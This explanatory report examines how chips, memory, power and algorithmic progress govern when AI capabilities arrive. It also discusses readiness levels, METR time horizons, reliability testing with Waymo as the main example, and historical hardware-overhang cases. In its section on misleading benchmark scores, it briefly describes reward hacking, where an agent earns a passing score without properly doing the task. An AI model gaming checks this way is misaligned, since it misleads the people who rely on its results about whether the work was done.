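# Compute and hardware limits on the timing of AI progress

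## What does it mean for an AI capability to wait for hardware?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips, which need memory to feed them data, buildings to house them and power plants to supply them with electricity. This hardware provides compute, the computing work that a developer uses or has available. An AI capability waits for hardware when people understand in principle how to produce it, but the hardware it needs does not exist or is too scarce. Someone who says that an AI system able to run a research laboratory is waiting for hardware, for example, accepts that such a system is possible and is arguing about when it will arrive.

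Compute is also the largest expense in AI development. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists.

### Counting computing work

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a machine's speed. Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent leading model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, that would take about 400 million years.

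AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second at 16-bit precision, meaning each number takes up 16 binary digits. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or a little over three A100s to one H100. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI bases its conversions on 8-bit arithmetic, but the ratios between chips are usually the same as with 16-bit arithmetic.

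H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, and a chip can fall well short of its peak if data reaches it too slowly. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips, so two H800s would count as two H100-equivalents even though they do less work in practice.

### Three routes to a delay

A capability may have to wait for hardware because no available machine can train the model. Training is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do this, and it would also run out of memory. xAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, which would finish in 58 days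 at their rated speed (real runs take longer because no large system sustains that speed). Even with the complete recipe for Grok 4, a researcher in 2010 would have had no machine that could train it.

The number of chips one developer can buy and connect matters much more here than the number that exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If all of them could work together at rated speed, they would complete Grok 4's training in about nine hours.

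A hardware shortage can also delay a capability by slowing the earlier search for the method. Suppose a laboratory has 40 candidate ideas for training a better model, and each test occupies 1,000 chips for a month. Testing them all would take 20 months with 2,000 chips, but only two months with 20,000. Even if the resulting model takes little compute to train, having the smaller number of chips would delay the capability by a year and a half.

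Developers spend heavily on this exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6 and 12.3 percent of this spending, respectively. Exploration's share of the actual operations is probably smaller than its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Heavy spending on experiments also doesn't prove that more chips would have brought the discoveries sooner, since a laboratory can also run short of good ideas or of people to interpret the results.

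The discovery delay is longest for the first developer to reach a capability. A follower can skip many of the failed experiments by reading the papers, studying the leader's model or just learning that something works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures and found that MiniMax fits it but Z.ai does not. Their comparison covers only three companies, so it is weak evidence either way.

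The last way a capability can wait for hardware is at inference, when a finished model runs to answer requests or carry out tasks. The capability exists, but the hardware cannot deliver it fast enough, cheaply enough or to enough people. In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were hitting five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim explains that if ten times more people use AI ten times more heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times more compute. The limits also reflect pricing. Heim points out that a flat monthly fee lets heavy users consume more compute than they pay for, and that companies currently prefer rationing to raising the price.

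Speed can matter even where there is plenty of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that leading models write about 100 words per second, so a 1,000-word answer takes around ten seconds. That is fast enough for an essay but too slow for a car that has to reason about how to avoid a collision.

Research, training and inference use much the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides developers' compute into these three categories, and Heim mentions recent reports that put the research and development share at about 60 percent. A company that doesn't have enough chips to serve its customers can therefore take some from its researchers, which shortens the wait for customers but delays research.

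### The parts of the machine

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The work takes hundreds of steps, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Another plant then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips.

A processor die is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Advanced packaging joins the die and its memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

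The finished chips go into a data center, a building or campus that houses computers and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. People describe the size of these sites by their power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor or the average electricity use of Seattle. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the servers, cooling and other equipment around it bring the total to about 2,000 watts per chip, so a gigawatt supports about 500,000 chips.

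### How a bottleneck works

A bottleneck is the input whose scarcity limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. Suppose each AI system needs one processor, eight memory stacks and two kilowatts of power. The number of systems that can run is then the smallest of three quantities:

systems = min(processors, memory stacks ÷ 8, kilowatts ÷ 2)

Say the industry starts with 100,000 processors, 560,000 memory stacks and 180,000 kilowatts.

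| Supply | Enough processors for | Enough memory for | Enough power for | Systems running | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 | Memory |
| Memory up by half | 100,000 | 105,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | Power |
| Power up by half as well | 100,000 | 105,000 | 135,000 | 100,000 | Processors |

At the start, 30,000 processors sit idle because there isn't enough memory, and doubling the number of processors would only leave more of them idle. Raising the memory supply by half increases output by only 29 percent, because power then becomes the limit. Raising power by half then adds only another 11 percent. For output to keep growing, all the inputs must grow together, and the slowest-growing input limits the rate.

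The quantities are invented but close to real ones (an H100 carries five or six memory stacks). The fixed recipe is the least realistic part. Designers can build chips that use less memory, and AI companies can outbid other buyers for a scarce part as long as those buyers still have some. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies. If they had bought all the rest, they would have had at most a ninth more HBM and packaging, but about eight times as many dies.

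### What better methods change

The amount of hardware that a capability needs falls with algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that gives the same performance from less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some starting date. If a developer trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, using methods three times as efficient as those of the starting date, the effective compute is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

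So a capability that waits for hardware is also waiting for software, and a gain in either shortens the wait. If a capability needs *R* times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

wait = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

A capability that needs 100 times today's effective compute would arrive in 6.6 years if physical compute doubles every year and methods don't improve. If methods also double in efficiency every year, *g* is 4 and the wait halves to 3.3 years. These growth rates are illustrative, and how fast methods really improve is disputed. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of gain are interchangeable, which may not hold when a new method helps only on a very large machine.

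To say when a capability arrives, one also needs a measure of capability. A common one is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert takes, at which an AI system should succeed with a stated reliability. Researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks and then run the AI system on the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve gives the probability of success *p* from the logarithm of the human time *t*:

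*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b* log *t*)</sup>)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half, where log *t* = *a*/*b*. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because a system is more reliable on shorter tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the AI system may finish them in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a 50 percent horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, then a leading model. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. A forecaster can use such a trend to express a hardware shortage in months of delay, at least for software work, which the tasks mostly test.

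### Ceiling, delay, price and growth rate

People who say AI will "run out" of chips or power can mean very different things, and people often treat a good argument for one of these claims as if it supported another.

A physical ceiling is a level that a given technology cannot pass, however much money is spent. Numerical precision is one example. Halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and designers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Many supposed ceilings can be worked around. The largest power plant in the United States can generate around 7 GW, and a leading training run might need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than that plant could supply. But as Ostrovsky notes, a company could link several data centers by fiber-optic cable and train one model across them.

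A construction delay postpones an AI capability only until the hardware is ready to use. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs around two years to build. Lead times, from the decision to build to first use, can shrink when a company hurries. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. But Colossus 1 is weak evidence that the largest sites could be built as fast, because it began at 140 MW and Abilene is planned for 1.2 GW.

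When the only obstacle is a high price, anyone willing to pay can get the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will use two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 GW. Whether anyone buys it depends on what they expect to earn from it. Prices also fall. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years. At that rate, a buyer who needs 100 times more compute must wait nearly 17 years on a fixed budget, but only about eight if they can raise the budget tenfold.

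Slower growth is the easiest of the four to mistake for a halt, but each year still brings far more compute than the one before. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, after a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. For a time, a developer can increase its compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the chips, but a developer with a quarter of the world's compute can double its share only twice. After that, its growth depends on total chip production.

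Slower growth in effective compute causes longer delays for capabilities that need more of it. If effective compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, a capability that needs ten times today's level arrives 1.7 years later, and one that needs 10,000 times today's level arrives 6.6 years later. A single two-year construction delay sets either capability back by at most two years.

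## How can one tell whether a technology is good enough for its intended use?

A technology can work in a demonstration and still be years away from being fit for its intended use. The most widely used scale for describing that gap is technology readiness levels (TRLs), which Stan Sadin devised at NASA headquarters in 1974. NASA formally defined seven levels in 1989 and extended the scale to nine in the 1990s. The US Department of Defense, the European Space Agency and the European Union later adopted it.

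| Level | What people have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a concept or an application |
| 3 | Experiments or analysis show that the critical function is possible |
| 4 | The components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work in conditions that resemble actual use |
| 6 | A prototype works in conditions that resemble actual use |
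| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting (for NASA, in space) |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system has done its job in actual use |

To assess a system, engineers list the components it can't work without and find the most realistic conditions in which each has done what the system needs. For example, a space telescope's camera might have a lens that has flown on earlier missions, which puts it at level 9, and a new cooling unit that has only worked in a vacuum chamber on the ground, which puts it at level 5. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020), which adapts the scale to machine learning, gives a system the level of its least mature part, so the camera is at level 5. Even this rule can overstate readiness, because parts that work well alone can fail when combined. The rule also applies to software, so an excellent model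 that depends on an untested data pipeline is only as ready as the pipeline.

A technology's level depends on what it is used for. A chip that has run in data centers for years is at level 9 for that use, but at a much lower level for use in a satellite, where radiation can corrupt its memory. The levels also don't measure how much longer development will take. New technologies often stall between levels 5 and 7, a stretch engineers call the "valley of death", where realistic trials are expensive and important problems remain unsolved.

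### Can anyone make enough of it?

A working prototype is weak evidence that a factory can make thousands of them. In 2005 the US Department of Defense adopted a companion scale of ten manufacturing readiness levels. At level 4, a laboratory can make the item. At level 8, a pilot production line has been demonstrated and is ready to start making small quantities. At level 10, the factory is producing at the full planned rate. Assessors ask what each unit costs, whether suppliers can deliver the materials and whether someone without a PhD could make it.

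A technology can work in a test but not be ready for large-scale use. For example, a new AI chip might run perfectly in a test server while nine out of ten chips from the production line are defective. Similarly, an AI capability might work in tests, with a shortage of inference hardware the only thing preventing wide use.

### Ready for how wide a task?

Readiness is harder to judge for AI than for a rocket valve because people use one name for systems of very different breadth. "Machine translation" covers both a program that translates weather bulletins between two languages and one that could interpret any conversation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore charted readiness against generality. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying AI systems by readiness, explains that they observed that a system for a narrow, controlled domain can reach the highest readiness levels while the general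 version is still basic research.

A statement such as "machine translation is at level 9" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scope. Specifying it also resolves some disagreements about whether a technology has arrived. One person may be thinking of driverless taxis in central Phoenix, and the other of a car that can drive anywhere in a snowstorm.

*RAIL* includes generality in a single scale by settling the scope first and then assigning one level. When the evidence fits two neighboring levels, it assigns the lower one. This caution suits a buyer, who loses more from trusting an immature system than from waiting, but a forecaster who always rounded down would tend to date each technology's arrival too late.

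### Five requirements

Readiness levels record how realistic the tests were, but someone still has to decide what the technology must achieve. For an AI system, the intended use should supply five numbers:

- performance, meaning how difficult a task the system can do and how good the result is
- reliability, the share of attempts that succeed
- speed, the time from request to result
- cost per task
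- available volume, the number of tasks the provider's hardware can handle in a day.

A technology is ready for a use only when it passes all five tests. Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to settle its claims (all figures are invented).

| Requirement | The insurer needs | The system delivers | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Claims that take a person up to 2 hours | Up to 3 hours | Yes |
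| Reliability | 99% settled correctly | 97% | No |
| Speed | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Cost per task | $5 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Available volume | 10,000 claims a day | 15,000 | Yes |

The insurer could have the system process every claim twice and send any disagreement to a person. If that raised reliability to 99 percent, the time would increase to eight minutes and the cost to $3, both still acceptable. But the same chips would handle only 7,500 claims a day, so the insurer would need more of them to meet its required volume.

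Definitions of advanced AI often leave some of the five unspecified. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition lets the system cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labor and sets no minimum volume, so a system could qualify as AGI even if most employers couldn't afford it and there wasn't enough of it for the rest.

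### What a 16-hour horizon implies at higher reliability

Time horizons combine performance with reliability. On tasks at the usual 50 percent horizon, a system fails as often as it succeeds, and few employers would accept that without checking every result. Calculating the horizon at a higher success rate requires knowing how the risk of failure builds up over a task.

The simplest assumption is that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, is equally likely to fail at every moment. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. One possible reason is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and an agent that can't recover from mistakes must get every one right. If it has an even chance of completing each day's work, it has a one in four chance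 of completing two days' work.

On this assumption the 50 percent horizon, *h*, works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. For a task that takes a person time *t*,

probability of success = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

and the horizon at any other success rate *p* is

horizon at *p* = *h* × ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5

An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent completes tasks that take two working days half the time. Its horizon at 80 percent would be about 5.2 hours, because ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 is 0.322. At 99 percent the ratio is 0.0145, so the horizon would be only about 14 minutes.

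Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, provides a check on the half-life model. Its 50 percent horizon is given only as at least 16 hours, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives METR's 80 percent figure as 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 40 percent shorter than the half-life model predicts from a 16-hour horizon. If the true 50 percent horizon were 24 hours, the half-life model would predict 7.7 hours, and the gap would be wider.

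METR's other results show a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, while the half-life model predicts a factor of 3.1. Part of the gap could come from METR's method, which reads both horizons off a fitted curve. METR (2026) found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. Errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people have a similar effect. Even when METR allows for those errors, four different curves put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at five to six times its 80 percent horizon.

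So success rates fall off more gradually with task length than a single constant risk implies. Compared with the half-life model, agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time:

probability of success = e<sup>−(*t*/*λ*)<sup>*κ*</sup></sup>

Here *λ* sets the time scale and *κ* sets how the risk changes during the task. The half-life model is the special case where *κ* is 1 and the risk is constant. A lower value means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of constant risk.

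He may have conceded too much. The same curve can appear even if the risk never changes within any task, as long as some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 32 hours and the other half have a half-life of two hours. Across all the tasks, 27 percent of attempts fail in the first two hours. Of the attempts still going after eight hours, only 7 percent fail in the next two, because by then nearly all the attempts at the riskier tasks have failed.

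Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can't distinguish these explanations when the 80 percent horizon is a quarter or less of the 50 percent horizon, and Mythos Preview's is under a fifth. A better test is to run the same task repeatedly. If the risk is constant within each task, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once, and requiring four successes out of four should cut the horizon to a quarter. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, this requirement cut the horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. This could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao concludes that deciding between them would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

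The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The second and third curves in the table both pass through Mythos Preview's two figures if we treat the 16 hours as exact.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (half-life) | 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes |

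None of the 99 percent values is a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The difference between the curves' estimates can be much larger when researchers fit the curves to all the data. Ord cites a Weibull estimate of the 99 percent horizon that is one-twentieth of the logistic estimate.

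A 50 percent success rate can also be an average of tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembled the first group could use GPT-5 long before its average reliability looked good enough, provided the company could identify those tasks in advance.

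Running an agent several times can make it more reliable if a program can recognize a correct answer. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 99.2 percent of the time, using up to three times the compute. But repeated attempts don't help on a task that the agent fails every time.

### How much evidence does high reliability take?

Even a very reliable system needs a lot of testing before anyone can know how reliable it is. Driving is the clearest case because human drivers set a high standard. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it has a lower death rate.

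Suppose the fleet is really no safer than human drivers, with a probability *F* of a death in any given mile. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer, this chance has to be no more than 5 percent. Otherwise a fleet with an ordinary death rate could too easily pass by luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

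*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

With *F* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. This is the minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

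*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car-industry groups used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a test designed for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived without a normal distribution.

For small failure rates, the number of tasks the formula requires is roughly three divided by the failure rate. Showing that an AI agent fails less than 1 percent of the time therefore takes about 300 different tasks without a failure. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its suite, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. An agent that completed all 228 would have shown only that its failure rate on similar tasks is below about 1.3 percent.

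Driverless fleets have now driven distances that seemed unattainable when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most.

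| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts, and that difference is far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over the distance that Waymo's cars drove, so even a record of no deaths would just miss 95 percent confidence. RAND later repeated its argument with the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the minimum distance to about 267 million miles. Waymo's distance would just exceed that. Because the result changes with the choice of year,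 there is reason not to treat the threshold as exact.

Waymo chose the methods behind its own comparison, so outside checks are valuable. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024 and found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than with human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin. Waymo's longer record shows 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but it covers a different period and type of crash. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The evidence therefore supports the view that the cars are ready for mapped city streets, but there is little evidence about other roads.

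Waymo also collected this evidence while carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had argued that test-driving could not prove a fleet safe before its release, and Waymo used other methods to decide when its cars were ready. For any use in which failures must be very rare, people will probably have to decide whether to deploy a technology before its record can prove it reliable enough.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

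A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers often announce a new AI model with its benchmark scores. Judging readiness requires asking how closely those tasks resemble the intended use. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and standards that no program can score. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic check. For example, code can pass all its tests but be too badly organized for a team to maintain.

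METR bases an AI agent's time horizon on how long tasks take skilled contractors who are new to the project. An experienced employee would often need less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace a day's work by someone who knows the job.

A few tasks can also change a score substantially. METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when it excluded public tasks. A developer could have trained its model on the answers to such tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Most of the difference came from five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Someone who plans to use the model for similar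 machine-learning work might reasonably trust the higher figure, but the lower one is probably the better guide for other work.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. Before an evaluation, METR chooses a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, and adjusts it on practice tasks to remove spurious failures. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without properly doing the task. A company that uses the same model with a weaker scaffold may get worse results than METR. If nobody reviews the output, the company may also count some hacked results as successes.

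Even an accurate score doesn't cover three of the five requirements. METR doesn't publish the exact time its agents take, because this varies greatly with which company runs the model and how the agent is set up. A buyer would have to measure speed and cost on their own tasks, and ask the provider how many of those tasks it has enough chips to run each day.

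## Were earlier predictions that AI must wait for hardware right?

By the early 1980s, researchers were arguing that AI needed a different kind of computer, and enough time has passed to check some of their claims. The best-known case is the neural network, the technique behind today's leading models. It passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them.

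### From backpropagation to AlexNet

Most of the training method existed decades before it worked well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963. This procedure works backward from a network's error to calculate how each connection should change. Researchers reinvented it in 1976 and again in the 1980s. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image, appeared in 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989.

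But deep networks, which have many layers, were not widely accepted until after 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

Slow chips explain much of the delay. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), which breaks down into many small calculations that a machine can do at the same time. The central processing units (CPUs) in ordinary computers do only a few at once and often wait for data from memory. Hooker estimates that microprocessor performance improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. AlexNet took five to six days to train, so on a machine a thousand times slower it would have taken about 16 years.

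AlexNet also ran on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were made for video games and do many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores, the separate processors within a chip, to train a network that classified cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Part of the reduction came from dividing the work more cleverly, so the comparison overstates what the chips contributed.

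Training datasets had also grown. LeCun's 1989 network learned from about 7,300 images of handwritten digits, while AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, most of which could not have been collected before the web. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and a network that large would probably have memorized LeCun's digits without learning much that applied to new images.

Better methods made a smaller difference to speed. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used a simpler kind of unit that made training about six times faster in one of their tests. They also switched off half the units in some layers at random during training, which made the network less likely to memorize its examples and improved accuracy in a way that a faster chip could not have.

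Dividing the credit among these inputs by percentage makes little sense, because lacking any one of them would have held back progress. Their dates do help separate their effects. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs by 2004 to 2006, but ImageNet's labeled photographs did not exist until 2009. Hardware can therefore explain most of the wait from 1989 to the mid-2000s. It explains the last few years of the wait less well, although GPUs were still getting faster.

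### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. An idea that runs badly on existing machines looks like a bad idea, so nobody pays to build machines that would suit it, and it continues to run badly.

Neural networks waited decades for suitable hardware. Specialized AI computers existed in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine of 1985, but most suited programs that reasoned with logical rules, the dominant approach at the time. The favored programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also handled logic better than neural networks. Neural-network chips of the 1990s were promising but too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. GPUs arrived only because people wanted better video games. So the obstacle was partly commercial, and a funder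 who believed in neural networks could have shortened the wait.

People can also forget an idea before the hardware for it exists. In 1837 Charles Babbage designed the analytical engine, a mechanical computer that could in theory be programmed to do any calculation. He never built it, partly because he had difficulty making components precise enough. When suitable electronics existed a century later, engineers had to rediscover his main ideas.

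Hooker argues that the lottery has become harsher as chips have specialized in the operations that current neural networks use. Her example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips suited to transformers, the standard design for language models, may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, an alternative that might prove better in the long run.

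Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on chips designed for them, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to settle. The historical examples are also a biased sample, since people remember the neglected ideas that eventually worked and forget those that would have failed on any machine. The hardware lottery is a good reason to doubt that a method's failure on today's hardware is final, but researchers can't use it to identify which failed methods deserve another chance.

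### Chess at the speed of old computers

Chess allows a more direct test, because a modern program can be run at the speed of an old machine. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to a timeline in *Chess*, a post on the blog Coding Horror, the project's machines went from 50,000 positions per second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, so their speed doubled about once a year. In 1997 it was reasonable to conclude that beating the champion took a supercomputer.

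Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested this with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016 that doesn't use a neural network. The measure of strength was the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference *d* between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 percent, with a draw counting as half a win. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850.

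Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. Stockfish then played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, which gave a rating for each speed. Hippke used old benchmarks to convert the speeds into millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and matched those to processors and their release dates.

Stockfish's rating was about 3,400 at modern speed, around 100,000 MIPS, and fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale for desktop computers in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. So with the right program, an ordinary PC could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did.

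Hippke thinks the speed estimates are probably accurate to within 20 percent, and the dates could be off by up to two years. Stockfish also had more memory than some old machines had, but Hippke later reported that memory size changes the rating by only a few points. A second version of the experiment in 2021 gave somewhat different numbers but the same pattern.

This is an example of hardware overhang, in which existing hardware could support much greater capability with better software. In chess, the overhang reached a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. It was smaller on the oldest machines, because even an excellent program can do little on a very slow computer.

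The result doesn't mean that programmers in 1994 could have written Stockfish 8. Its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and small improvements take many games to detect. A change worth five Elo points raises the expected score from 50 to 50.7 percent. If half the games are draws, distinguishing that gain from luck takes roughly 10,000 games. At one minute per game on a 100,000-MIPS machine, the test would take a week. On the 486, examining the same positions would take about 27 years.

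A capability may therefore run on old hardware but have needed newer hardware to be discovered. The 27-year figure exaggerates the difficulty, since a programmer in 1994 could have tested with shorter games, used many machines or had the right ideas. But the date when a machine could have run a program is at best the earliest date for the capability, because discovering the program may take much longer.

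In a second experiment, Hippke tested how much new hardware could improve an old program's play. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster. The old program needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one, so the 2021 processor would have given it only a quarter of what it needed. If processors kept improving at the same rate, the old program would need about another five years to catch up to Stockfish 13. The experiment covered only fast games, so the ratio could be different at tournament speed.

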